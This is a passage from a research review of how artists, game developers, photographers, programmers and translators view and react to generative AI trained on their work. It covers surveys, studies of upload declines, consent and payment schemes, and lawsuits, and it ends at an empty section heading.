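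The questions also differed. The painters rated their own attitude to using AI in creative work, while GDC asked about AI's effect on an industry. Those answers can differ widely. In Creative Boom's earlier survey, most creatives used AI but few thought it was good for the industry. The painter whose output rose sharply while her salary stayed the same could have given Meng and colleagues a high score and GDC a negative answer.

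The difference in wording does not fully explain why the painters and GDC's respondents moved apart, because they also did so on the most comparable question. The painters rated a statement that AI may reduce demand for artists' work or affect their careers, which is close to what GDC asked. Their agreement fell substantially between 2022 and 2024, and by 2025 it was about 2.5 among the five professionals and nearly 4 among the hobbyists. The low scores are hard to interpret, since five of the 14 painters described lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment in that year's interviews.

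The labour market is an obvious possible explanation, since people may judge AI more harshly in a shrinking industry. In GDC's surveys, the share of respondents laid off in the previous 12 months rose from 11% in 2025 to 17% in 2026, and almost half of those laid off in the past two years had not found another job. But in 2025, developers who had lost their jobs were no more likely than the rest to have concerns about AI, although most respondents had concerns, which left little room for a difference. In 2026, companies gave automation or AI as a reason for only 6% of layoffs, though respondents often suspected it. The study of American artists' earnings that Gallup describes also found little sign of a general fall. Fear of what employers will do next could still be spreading among people who have kept their jobs, which would be consistent with the theory of economic threat.

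Pressure from employers probably explains creators' use of generative AI better than it explains their attitudes. Among GDC's respondents, the share whose company required them to use it rose from 2% in 2024 to 4% and then 6%, far too few to account for the majority with negative views. The painters faced mostly informal pressure from colleagues and clients. Pressure can also improve or worsen attitudes, since a person who has to use a tool every day may discover its merits or come to resent it.

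Colleagues' views of what is acceptable may matter more. One Chinese painter said that by 2023 people in her group were posting AI drafts as casually as any other draft. In GDC's 2026 survey, however, a Californian game designer wrote that they told nobody about using AI because they feared a backlash. Professional bodies also differ. Daum's *Generative AI draws positive praise at KCA forum* reports that the Korea Cartoonists Association held a forum in March 2026 to counter what it called "vague fears about the technology". At the time, the Association of Photographers in Britain was campaigning against "industrial-scale theft". Such norms affect what people admit to researchers and perhaps, over time, what they believe. They could also explain why artists and programmers in the same studios ended up with similar opinions, and why 99% of the people Jiang and colleagues reached through artists'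 own networks disliked generative AI.

Country is the hardest explanation to test, because the painters differ from GDC's respondents in so many other ways. About 1% of GDC's 2026 sample lived in China. The Chinese students in the acceptance studies were also willing to use AI, but so were half or more of the American professionals in Adobe's survey. The share of Japanese game companies that use AI, 51%, is no sign that Japan is more receptive, though it is sometimes cited as one, because 52% of GDC's respondents in 2026 said their own companies used generative AI. Country may well affect attitudes, but a convincing test would put the same questions to artists in similar jobs in each country for several years.

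### Use can become normal while the grievance remains

In both series, creators kept using generative AI as their concerns about it grew. The share of GDC respondents who used it rose from 31% in 2024 to 36% in 2026, while the share who thought it was harming their industry almost tripled. The painters adopted it with reservations, and some of those reservations grew once it was part of their routine. Acceptance models describe the painters' initial adoption fairly well, but they do little to explain why people go on using a tool while thinking worse of it.

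There is good evidence that the grievance about training persists. Large majorities of British photographers refused two years running to license their pictures, and game developers named intellectual property theft among their concerns in 2025 and the source of the data among their main objections in 2026. The theories of ownership and procedural justice predict this, since most developers of generators have neither stopped using the work nor asked permission to use it. It is less clear whether the grievance is growing, because the increase in photographers' refusals may be due to chance and GDC's questions about ethics and impact cover much more than training.

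Adoption figures are a poor guide to whether artists have changed their minds, because they include artists who use AI but still object to it. A senior visual artist in Ukraine told GDC in 2026, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

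## What creators do when their work enters a training set

Art websites date every upload, so researchers can track what creators do about AI as well as what they say in surveys. Researchers have used these records to study four events between 2020 and 2023. The creators most affected uploaded less after each one, and the estimated declines ranged from 10% to about 45%. It is harder to tell whether they were reacting to the use of their work as training data or to competition from AI images.

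### Estimating what would have happened anyway

A fall in uploads after an event does not show that the event caused it, since people often lose interest in a website over time. Researchers therefore look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that affects some people but not others who are otherwise similar. They can then use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among unaffected people from the change among affected ones:

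Effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Suppose, as an invented example, that a website releases some members' pictures for AI training. Those members' average uploads fall from 10 a month to 6, while other members' uploads fall from 9 to 8. The estimated effect is (6 − 10) − (8 − 9) = −3 uploads a month, or 30% of what the affected members uploaded before.

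This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the release. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups' uploads followed similar trends before the release. The assumption is harder to defend when one group starts well above the other. If affected members fall from 6 uploads to 3 and the others from 2 to 1, the formula gives an effect of −2, even though both groups halved their uploads and the release may have changed nothing.

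### Photographs released for AI training

Unsplash is a website where photographers share pictures, most of which anyone may use for free. On August 6, 2020, it announced a dataset of 25,000 nature pictures that companies could use to train commercial AI. Contributors received no payment and could not opt out, though they could delete their pictures or accounts.

Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, compared 8,298 contributors whose pictures were in Unsplash's dataset with 3,754 who had suitable pictures that Unsplash left out. In a 2025 revision, they estimate that inclusion reduced uploads by 1.1 pictures a month, or 38%. In May 2023, 96% of the contributors who were left out still had pictures on the site, and included contributors were about 0.8 percentage points less likely to.

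This comparison comes closest to separating the effect of having work used in training from the effect of competition. Both groups took nature photographs, so image generators should have competed with both. The comparison group was also somewhat affected, because Unsplash released its full catalogue too, though only for non-commercial research.

The selection was partly accidental. Unsplash limited the database to 25,000 nature pictures, all of which its editors had already selected for quality. Pictures with higher confidence scores for the label "nature" from the recognition software tended to come first, though this explained little of the order. But photographers with more suitable pictures had more chances of being included. Those included had been uploading about 2.9 pictures a month, compared with about one for the others.

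This difference makes the 38% doubtful. The paper's averages allow a rough check. Included contributors made up 69% of the sample, so the average for everyone before the release was about 2.3 uploads a month. Over the whole period of about 51 months, 18 of them before the release, it was only 1.46. The average after the release must then have been about:

(51 × 1.46 − 18 × 2.3) ÷ 33 = 1.0

To have lost 1.1 more uploads than the others, included contributors must have gone from 2.9 to about 1.25, while the others went from 1 to about 0.45. Those are falls of 57% and 55%. The inputs are rounded, so the real gap may be wider, but the proportional effect of inclusion could be much smaller than 38%. Peukert and colleagues also tried a type of regression that compares proportions. They call their results broadly robust to this method, but say the method is sensitive to the heaviest uploaders.

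It is also unclear how many contributors knew that the dataset included their pictures. Unsplash announced the dataset on its blog and summarised blog posts in a newsletter that members received by default, but a contributor could have read about the dataset without checking whether it included her work. Peukert and colleagues argue that people must have known, because uploads fell by 45% among contributors with several pictures in the dataset and by 22% among those with one. But contributors with several pictures had uploaded far more to begin with (5.1 a month, compared with 1.4), so the same proportional decline would look larger for them.

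The timing raises another doubt. Peukert and colleagues start their "after" period on June 25, when Unsplash created the dataset, and describe the fall as immediate. But Unsplash did not announce the dataset until August 6, so any fall before then cannot have been a reaction to the announcement.

Professionals seem to have reacted more strongly. Inclusion reduced uploads by about 1.6 pictures a month among photographers who advertised themselves for hire, and by 0.7 among the rest. Peukert and colleagues take this as a sign of economic motives. It could also mean that professionals feel more ownership of their pictures, or that they had more uploads to lose.

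Among the 1,084 contributors whose Instagram activity the researchers could also compare, inclusion in the training set had almost no effect on how much they posted, so it does not seem to have driven them out of photography. The researchers could see only each person's 20 latest posts, which tilted this group towards less active users.

### Generators launched by art websites

DeviantArt's launch of DreamUp in November 2022 gave members two grievances, the generator and the use of their work to train it. Lin compared digital artists with craft artists, who make things such as jewellery, dolls and woodwork by hand, and excluded anyone who used AI. After the launch, digital artists published 21% fewer works relative to the craft artists.

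The 21% measures how much more strongly artists reacted if a generator could produce work like theirs. It doesn't measure the effect of inclusion alone, because DeviantArt had included the craft artists' pictures too. The launch came less than three months after Stable Diffusion was released, when AI images were spreading quickly, so digital artists might have lost motivation generally. But that would probably have affected their Instagram posts too, and among 1,467 artists who used both sites, digital artists did not post less on Instagram.

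Lin's sample consists of artists whose work DeviantArt featured on its daily page before 2021 and who stayed active afterwards. It leaves out artists who closed their accounts in protest, which may make the estimate too low. But successful artists may react more than others, which would make the estimate too high for artists in general.

LOFTER, a Chinese website for art and fan fiction, launched a profile-picture generator on March 6, 2023 and withdrew it two days later after complaints. The site said it had not trained the generator on members' work. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Huang, Fu and Ghose, 2026) found that artists posted less after the launch.

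The researchers had no unaffected group on the same site at the same time, so they compared artists with earlier members at the same stage of membership. For example, they compared artists who had joined 12 months before the generator launched with artists who had joined 15 to 19 months before, whose first 15 months on the site were over by the launch.

Lin cites a 2023 version of this research as finding that the number of works fell by 40% to 50%. In the published paper's online appendix, the estimates that can be converted to percentages imply 23% fewer works in the first month, 45% fewer in the second and 44% fewer in the third, so they support Lin's figure only for the second and third months. Other methods also show a fall, but its size varies considerably with the comparison group.

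This design cannot separate the generator's effect from anything else that discouraged artists in spring 2023. A general decline in posting is less likely, however, because existing members of Graffiti Kingdom, another Chinese site, posted slightly more after it banned AI-generated art on February 22, 2023. Some of that increase may have come from artists who used both sites and shifted their work away from LOFTER.

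Huang and colleagues conclude that artists reacted more to what each policy implied about the site's attitude to human work than to the generator or the ban itself. In *When Adding is Subtracting*, an NYU Stern research summary, they add that such decisions signal to people how much others will value their skills. This is close to Lind and Tyler's account of why people want a say in decisions.

In artists' posts on LOFTER, the most common objections to AI were that it might replace artists, produced poor work and infringed copyright. Huang and colleagues used a language model to sort the posts by main reason. In a sample of about 100 posts, its label matched the one chosen by most human readers 81% of the time.

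### Competition from AI images on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese website for anime and manga art. On October 3, 2022, an American company launched NovelAI's image generator, which was unusually good at this style. Researchers studied the effects on Pixiv of this launch, which involved no decision by the site. By November, AI images made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics, because the generator could not keep a character's appearance consistent from panel to panel.

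*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses this difference to compare about 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. Fewer than 0.5% of existing members took up AI as their main tool. Newcomers made most of the AI images, and new illustrators who relied on AI posted about 15 pictures a month, roughly ten times as many as existing illustrators.

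Bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures, fell by about 30% per illustration relative to comics, a much larger change than the one in uploads. Illustrators often rely on viewers' attention to sell subscriptions and commissions, so losing it was a plausible reason to post less. Illustrators who linked mainly to shops or paid subscriptions cut their uploads by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for the rest, but the difference was only borderline significant.

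Kim and colleagues also compared franchises such as Pokémon and Naruto. For each one, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of illustrations before it. Where this ratio was 0.5 higher, bookmarks fell by about 45% more and uploads by about 7% more. The bookmark result was very clear, but the upload result missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.075).

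Even this comparison does not rule out anger about training as an explanation. Kim and colleagues point out that AI images may be more common in some franchises because there is more training data for those franchises. Illustrators in those franchises may therefore have faced both the most competition and the most copying of their work.

The Pixiv study covers nearly every artist on the site, so it also allows a comparison between prolific and less prolific artists. The most prolific 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, while the less prolific half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues conclude that the Unsplash and DeviantArt studies may overstate the effect on creators in general because they focused on productive and popular ones.

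| Study | Event | Comparison | Change in uploads | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peukert and colleagues | Unsplash releases pictures for commercial AI, 2020 | Contributors with suitable pictures left out of the dataset | −38%, but possibly much less | Use in training |
| Lin | DeviantArt adds a generator and includes members' work, 2022 | Craft artists | −21% | Training and competition together |
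| Huang and colleagues | LOFTER launches and withdraws a generator, 2023 | Earlier members at the same stage | −23% to −45% over three months | Reaction to the site's policy |
| Kim and colleagues | Another company launches an anime generator, 2022 | Comic artists | −10% | Mainly competition |

### Protest, self-protection or lost income

Artists who post less may be protesting against a website, keeping their work away from AI companies, or giving up on posting because it no longer benefits them. The results from DeviantArt fit protest best. Lost attention is an unlikely explanation for the fall in posting there, since Lin found no evidence that AI images drew viewers away from other artists. Artists who wanted to hide their work from all AI developers would also have had reason to post less on Instagram, where programs could copy it too. But they might have feared only DreamUp, and Lin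 considers fear of imitation as well as frustration as possible motives.

Artists shared fewer pieces on DeviantArt after DreamUp's launch, but not worse ones. Lin compared likes on Instagram to test whether artists were protecting themselves by holding back their best work. Works they posted on both sites had always received more likes than those they posted only on Instagram, and the gap did not change after the launch. On Unsplash, inclusion in a training set was associated with a 60% fall in new pictures that the site's editors singled out. This could mean that photographers held back their best work, but it could also reflect the editors' choices.

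Few contributors tried to withdraw the pictures Unsplash had released. Pictures in the dataset were about two percentage points more likely than other pictures to remain on the site until 2023. Deleting a picture would not have removed it from copies of the dataset that companies had already downloaded, so the decision to leave it up is weak evidence of how a contributor felt.

Lost income explains more of what happened on Pixiv, where bookmarks fell and the illustrators most exposed to AI changed what they made. They used fewer of the tags common on AI images and drew characters from more franchises. Someone who drew only Pokémon might add Naruto. These changes make sense as a way to find viewers, but they would do little to punish a website or keep pictures out of training data.

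Uploads are also an imperfect measure of opposition because some artists lose more than others when they stop posting. An Unsplash contributor loses publicity, but most pictures there earned no fees, while a DeviantArt illustrator may lose commissions. Nearly every DeviantArt artist could therefore have objected even though uploads there fell by only 21%, because most may have kept posting when they needed clients.

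### Why the fall at LOFTER outlasted the generator

LOFTER's generator was online for about two days, but artists were still posting less six months later. The appendix's estimates for this longer period can't be converted into percentage changes in posting, but they show the effect shrinking by about a third between the second month and the sixth, when the published results end. Similarly, Lin measured lower uploads at DeviantArt over a period that fell almost entirely after the site had reversed its default.

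If the simplest versions of the ownership and procedural justice theories were right, opposition should have eased after LOFTER withdrew the generator, apologised twice and denied using members' work. Artists may have disbelieved the denial or expected the site to try again. Such distrust could persist even after the site reversed the decision that caused it.

But uploads can stay lower after anger has gone. An artist who moved to another site in March 2023 might have had an audience there by September and no reason to return, even if she no longer minded what LOFTER had done or had started using AI herself. Huang and colleagues found larger falls in uploads among artists who used several sites, and so could move most easily, and among artists who disliked AI. Anger and ease of moving may therefore each explain part of the decline.

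## Whether consent, credit or payment reduces opposition

DeviantArt and LOFTER changed course only after artists complained, and uploads stayed low afterwards. Asking artists first and paying them might work better. This should help if artists mainly resent the procedure or feel that developers took their property, but do little if they see AI as a threat to their identity or machine-made art as wrong. The evidence suggests that nearly all creators want to be asked, many of them so that they can refuse.

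### What artists consider fair

*Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 459 artists, fewer than half of whom called themselves professionals. The researchers recruited some through social media, flyers and artists' groups, and the rest through a commercial survey panel. Of the artists surveyed, 80% wanted developers to disclose in detail which pictures they had trained their models on.

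The artists disagreed more about ownership. 41% agreed that an AI picture recognisably in their own style should count as their property, and 36% disagreed. Many artists who want to know what happens to their pictures therefore do not think they should own AI pictures in their style.

The survey also asked artists what compensation would be fair if someone trained a model on their work. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) reanalysed the survey, and a later version of the paper reports the answers of 252 practising artists in the United States. The table groups the answers from both papers.

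| Answer | All artists | US practising artists |
|---|---|---|
| A flat fee or a share of profits | 170 (36.6%) | 86 (34.1%) |
| No payment needed, but companies (or anyone else) should not profit | 133 (28.6%) | 68 (27.0%) |
| No payment needed, with no condition about profit | 104 (22.4%) | 63 (25.0%) |
| Not comfortable with any listed option | 42 (9.0%) | 25 (9.9%) |
| A tax on those who profit, or another answer | 16 (3.4%) | 10 (4.0%) |

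The first column adds up to 465 rather than 459, perhaps because a few artists gave two answers. The 104 artists in the third row include 82 who would donate their work. Only six artists chose the tax, although American musicians won a collective royalty fund in the 1940s.

Both papers describe some of these answers imprecisely. Lovato and colleagues write that half the artists needed no compensation but cared who profited. That half includes the 104 who expressed no concern about profit; without them, the share is 28.6%. They also report that 11.2% were not comfortable with any option, but that figure includes the ten people who answered "Other".

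The reanalysis labels one answer "no for-profit use", but the original wording was "I don't want for-profit companies to profit from my art". An artist could hold that view and still let a company use her pictures in a model it gives away. The label "Rejects all listed options" is also stronger than the original wording, which was about not feeling comfortable with them.

Money from a commercial developer would probably not satisfy the artists who object to others profiting, or those comfortable with none of the options. These two groups gave 38% of the answers. But artists were asked what compensation would be fair, not whether they would accept it, so someone who thinks a flat fee is fair might still turn one down.

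These artists were also unusually friendly to AI. About 45% called AI art a positive development, whereas 99% of the professionals Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed disliked generative AI. UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers* reports that close to 80% of the 203 visual artists in another survey had tried to keep their work out of training data.

The artists who would donate their work were mostly enthusiasts. Their odds of calling AI art a positive development were about 15 times as high as those of the comparison group. But in the reanalysis, the most common set of answers, given by 18 of the 252 artists, combined willingness to donate with the view that AI threatens art workers.

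### Wanting to be asked, and wanting to refuse

For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues interviewed 20 people: seven artists and designers, six writers, and seven programmers and other technical staff. All wanted payment if someone trained AI on their work, though many employees felt their salary covered this while they stayed in the job. Almost all wanted to be asked first.

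Their consent often depended on how good the AI was. One creative writer did not mind a client training AI on work it had paid for, but she worried that AI might one day be able to write a convincing novel. Almost everyone thought that AI could not yet replace them. People who consented on that assumption may change their minds as the tools improve, which is why Kyi and colleagues recommend that companies ask again as the technology changes.

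Some people could not realistically refuse to let their work be used for training. One employee said that staff could hardly tell the company not to train on their work, because it owned everything they made. Signing a contract that gives a company this ownership shows little about what a person thinks of AI training.

One product designer did not care if a company trained AI on designs he had made for work, but he would "never want" anyone to profit from his personal projects. The theory of psychological ownership predicts this, since he had put more of himself into those projects. It also suggests that payment would not overcome people's objections to the use of the work they care about most.

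Artists who want consent to be compulsory may still be unwilling to give it. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled fiction writers, found that all of them supported requiring both consent and compensation, but most would rather refuse consent because their objections went beyond pay.

British photographers seem to feel the same way. If the same members answered both questions in their association's 2026 survey, at least 75% both wanted training to be opt-in and had no interest in licensing their own pictures for it (85.3% + 89.9% − 100%).

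In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the issues that consent doesn't resolve. In spring 2024 they interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States, only one of whom earned their living mainly from art. Nine disliked generative AI, four were neutral and two liked it.

One fan artist compared training to tracing. Fan artists disapprove of copying someone's drawing without permission, but not of using a template that its maker published for others to draw over. By the same reasoning, this artist thought a generator trained on a "consensual dataset" was more ethical. But the artist also felt that judging art only by the finished product leads to a less empathetic world, an objection that licensed data would not address.

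Another artist said consent would make generators feel "a lot more ethical", but she still worried that people would use them to make sexual or derogatory pictures. Others were comfortable with private use of AI but not with anyone making money from it, much like the 133 artists in the earlier survey who did not want others to profit.

Consent also requires artists to trust that companies will honor their choice. One artist doubted that companies would respect an opt-out and had stopped putting work online. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), a paper from Sony AI, notes that many owners of online content have the same doubt. Artists with this doubt may ignore a fair offer because they expect the company to use their work even if they refuse.

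### Why some creators do not want credit

Credit seems to matter less than consent or payment, and it can make things worse. Kyi and colleagues cite earlier research in which creative workers gave up some pay to have their names on their work. But several of their own interviewees did not want credit for training an AI model. One writer thought nobody would recognise her name, and some employees felt the credit belonged to their company.

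Others feared being linked to whatever users generated. The product designer said he would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on his work. Crediting artists on a generator can put their names on pictures they never saw and would have refused to draw. Credit is therefore more likely to appeal to artists who can also control how people use the model.

### An offer that most illustrators did not take

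Kapwing, a video-editing company, tried to build a generator that artists would accept. Tess.Design's *Learnings from Paying Artists Royalties for AI-Generated Art*, the company's own account, describes a marketplace that opened in May 2024 and closed in January 2026. Each artist supplied pictures, which Kapwing used to train a separate model that imitated the artist's style. The artist would receive half the revenue whenever subscribers used that model. Kapwing also offered 25 founding artists advances of $300 to $4,000.

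Kapwing emailed 325 illustrators, most of whom worked for magazines and had distinctive styles. Of these, 6.5% joined, 22.4% firmly refused, 20.8% showed interest but never committed, and 50.2% did not reply. Of the about 94 people who gave a clear answer, 22% said yes. The company also approached 11 illustration agencies, and none agreed.

Half the illustrators did not reply, which is hard to interpret because people ignore unexpected emails for many reasons. The refusals are more informative. Some artists rejected AI altogether ("There is no such thing as ethical AI, full stop") or believed that people should make art by hand. These look like moral convictions that a larger royalty would probably not have changed.

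Other illustrators worried that anyone could now devalue their style. One did not want a cigarette brand to use it. Others feared the reaction of fellow artists, having seen people "get fried" for showing an interest in AI. They might have accepted the same offer if nobody else could find out. Kapwing does not say how many artists gave each reason, so its figures cannot show how many refused on moral grounds.

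The offer was also an imperfect test of consent. Kapwing built its models on Stable Diffusion, whose developers had trained it on other people's pictures without asking, so an illustrator who cared about other artists' consent as well as her own had a good reason to refuse. Accepting would also have meant selling a close substitute for her own commissions, which is a bigger step than licensing a few pictures for a general model. Tess's refusal rate may therefore overstate opposition to ordinary licences.

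Tess also brought in little money. It earned $12,172 in 20 months, and no artist received anything beyond the advance. Better pay might have attracted more of the undecided artists. Those who joined mentioned passive income, curiosity and the chance to hand off repetitive jobs such as wine labels. But only about a quarter of them used their free access to their own private model, so having control over it did not make most of them keen users.

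Licensed training data seems to reassure people who use generators, but a company's legal right to train on images does not always satisfy the people who made them. The designers and visual artists whom Kyi and colleagues interviewed preferred tools such as Adobe's Firefly, which they saw as trained on licensed or public-domain images, partly to avoid legal trouble. Creative Bloq's *Artists are collaborating with a new 'ethical' AI image generator* reports that some Adobe Stock contributors complained that they could not opt out.

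### Why accepting money is weak evidence of approval

Whether an artist accepts payment depends partly on what happens if she refuses. In a simple model, she accepts if:

Payment > q × H + M

H is how much the use of her work bothers her, in dollars. M is the harm to her from taking the money, such as guilt or the anger of other artists. The number q, between 0 and 1, is how much a refusal reduces the chance that the company uses her work.

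In an invented example, H is $5,000, M is $500, and a company offers the artist $3,000. If refusing would definitely keep her work out of the model (q = 1), she needs more than $5,500 and says no. If the company will use her work anyway (q = 0), she needs only $500 and says yes, even though her opinion of the company is the same.

The largest payment to creators so far was close to the second case. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for the pirated copies and not for the training. By April 2026, authors and publishers had filed claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 books covered, or 91.3%, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The payment was about $3,000 per book before legal fees and costs, and authors often had to share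 it with a publisher.

The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* puts the usual claim rate in class actions at about 10%. But the 91.3% figure is a share of books, not people. Reuters' *Thousands of authors seek share of Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) reported nearly 120,000 claimants, while the settlement's administrator had successfully sent notices to 506,194 potential class members. That suggests a rate of about 24%, though some of those people may not have owned any rights. According to *Advisory Proposals*, a web page that follows the case, Authors Alliance also pointed out that large publishers hold the rights to tens of thousands of the books.

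An author who disapproved of Anthropic had little reason to refuse the settlement money. The copying had already happened, so refusing could not prevent it. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that the whole fund, after fees and expenses, goes to those who claim, so refusing would not have punished the company either. An author who did nothing would still have lost the right to sue over the past copying.

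Claimants took compensation for a past wrong without licensing Anthropic to continue it. They kept the right to sue over anything Anthropic does with their books in future, and over what its models generate.

The number of people who left the settlement is also a poor measure of principled refusal. Only 350 people validly opted out, covering 1,802 books. Several of them then sued Anthropic and other AI companies for individual damages, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, so some authors may have left to seek more money.

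Responses to voluntary licences are better evidence of whether payment reduces opposition, but only if refusing has some effect. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins invited some non-fiction authors to let an AI company train on their books, for several thousand dollars split between author and publisher. An author could keep her book out of that deal by refusing, but she might have seen little point if she believed that other developers had already copied it from a pirate site.

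An experiment could measure the price of consent more directly. Researchers would ask each artist for the lowest payment she would accept, then draw an offer at random. If the offer was at least as high as her figure, the company would pay the amount drawn and use her work; otherwise it would have to leave her work out. Her figure would affect whether she was paid but not how much, so she would gain nothing by exaggerating. An artist who refused to name any price would show that her objection did not depend on money.

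### How payment could cost artists their customers

Payment may also leave part of the economic threat in place. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of a website that sells creators' pictures alongside a generator trained on them. The model has two creators, one of whom makes higher-quality work. Each will leave and withdraw her training data if she earns too little to cover her costs.

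Without payment for training data, the website has to protect both creators' sales. If the weaker creator sold too little, she would leave and the generator would get worse. The website therefore keeps the price of human-made pictures low enough that people keep buying hers.

That reason disappears once the website has to share the generator's revenue. Suppose, as an invented example, that the weaker creator needs $100 a month to stay. If she gets $100 from the generator, she will stay even if the website raises the price of human-made pictures until nobody buys hers. In the model, she has more money but no customers. The stronger creator also loses more sales as the generator improves.

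This result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data and on the generator earning nothing without it. Those conditions may hold for a stock-photo website, but not for a developer that has already copied millions of pictures from the web and does not need the artists to stay. The analysis also did not include artists' attitudes.

The model is still useful because it separates income from work. If artists mainly fear losing income, the payments should soften their opposition. But a painter who wants people to choose her paintings could feel worse, because her main role would now be to supply material for the AI that replaced her.

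### How many opponents would accept terms

The survey by Lovato and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how many opponents would accept some arrangement. Most of the 104 artists who asked for neither payment nor limits on profit were probably not opponents, so this estimate excludes them. Of the remaining 361 answers, about half favoured a payment or a tax, 37% objected to others profiting, and 12% were comfortable with none of the options.

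Under a stricter definition, opponents are the 129 artists in the survey who disagreed that AI art was a positive development. At most a third of them were comfortable with none of the options, because only 42 artists in the whole survey were.

Fewer artists agree to an actual licence. Only 22% of the illustrators who gave Kapwing a clear answer agreed, and only about 10% of the British photographers had any interest in licensing. Between a tenth and a half of opponents would probably accept the commercial terms offered so far, with professional illustrators and photographers near the lower end. Perhaps a tenth to a third would refuse any terms. The rest seem to want something a fee does not provide, such as a ban on corporate profit, control over what people generate, or assurance that a refusal will be honoured.

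These ranges are guesses based on small and very different samples. They also concern agreement rather than a change of attitude. An illustrator may sign a licence because she needs the money and still dislike generators as much as before.

The opposite can happen too. If procedural justice matters to artists, one who turns down a licence may resent the company less after it respects her refusal. Counting signed licences would not detect this change. To find out how common it is, researchers would have to ask artists what they think of a developer before it makes an offer, and again after it has honoured their refusal.

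## How other occupations respond to AI trained on their work

Companies have trained AI on the work of many people besides artists, usually without asking them. This alone doesn't explain why illustrators dislike AI, because most programmers like it even though their work was used too. Some mathematicians and office workers have protested, but mainly about things other than the copying of finished work.

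### Programmers

Coding assistants learned largely from code that programmers had put online. Much of it is on GitHub, Microsoft's website for open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse on certain conditions. GitHub and OpenAI trained their assistant, Copilot, on millions of these projects. Programmers' answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website, also became training data, and Stack Overflow now sells licences to its archive.

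Stack Overflow surveys programmers every year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | Question changed |
| Favourable to AI tools | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust the accuracy of AI tools | – | 43% | 33% | Question changed |

The usage figures come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Tech.co's *Survey*, an article on the 2025 results, gives the earlier figures on attitudes and trust, and Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives the latest.

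Programmers' use of AI tools rose sharply between 2023 and 2025 while their attitudes to the tools got worse, much as in the games industry. Disappointment with the results is a likely reason. In 2025, more programmers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). Attitudes were slightly better in 2026, when 22% of respondents viewed the tools unfavourably.

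Stack Overflow reports that 87% of programmers had some trust in AI's output in 2026, up from 31% a year earlier (Tech.co's figure is 33%). Most of that increase probably comes from new answer options. The most popular answer, chosen by 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", and only 7% trusted AI with important decisions. A programmer who checks every line could have said in 2025 that she distrusted AI and chosen the most popular answer in 2026 without changing her mind.

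The sample may also lean against AI. Respondents choose to take part and hear about the survey mainly through Stack Overflow, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64% visited the site less for simple questions. Programmers who take all their questions to a chatbot are less likely to see the invitation.

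The closest evidence on attitudes to AI training is from Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, in which 65% of programmers named missing or incorrect attribution as an ethical concern about AI. In May 2024, after Stack Overflow agreed to supply its archive to OpenAI, some users deleted or defaced their own answers in protest, and the company suspended some of them.

### The Copilot lawsuit

Five anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022, about ten weeks before Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI. Two lawyers, Matthew Butterick and Joseph Saveri, worked on both cases. A class action needs only a few plaintiffs, so one shows little about how an occupation as a whole feels.

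The programmers' case is mainly about credit. Open-source licences let people copy code on certain conditions, which often include keeping the author's name and the licence on every copy. The programmers say that Copilot sometimes reproduces their code almost word for word without either. They relied on a US law that forbids removing this information from a copy of a work.

A federal appeals court rejected that claim on September 16, 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), the judges held that Copilot does not remove the information, because the code it generates is new and never contained that information. They did not consider whether the defendants broke the law during training, because the programmers had not preserved that argument for appeal. A lower court had already dismissed most of the other claims in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, but two claims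 for breach of contract remain.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the decision a big win for internet users and programmers (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*). Many programmers build on other people's code every day, so broader copyright liability could hurt them too.

### Translators

Machine translation systems learn from sentences paired with human translations. Many translators supply clients with a "translation memory", a file that stores each sentence next to its translation, and agencies have collected these files for decades. Long before 2022, agencies paid translators a lower rate to correct a machine's draft than to translate from scratch.

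Translators seem to have lost more work to generative AI than illustrators have, but they also use it more. In the Society of Authors' survey of early 2024, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had lost work to it. Translators were also more likely to say it had reduced the value of their income (43% against 37%), yet more of them had used it.

Translators who lose work to AI therefore do not necessarily refuse to use it. A translator whose agency sends only machine drafts must correct them or find other clients, so her use of AI is weak evidence of her opinion of it. The society's translators also work mainly on books. Psychological ownership theory predicts that they would object more to training than translators of instruction manuals, but the survey did not compare the two groups.

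### Customer-service agents

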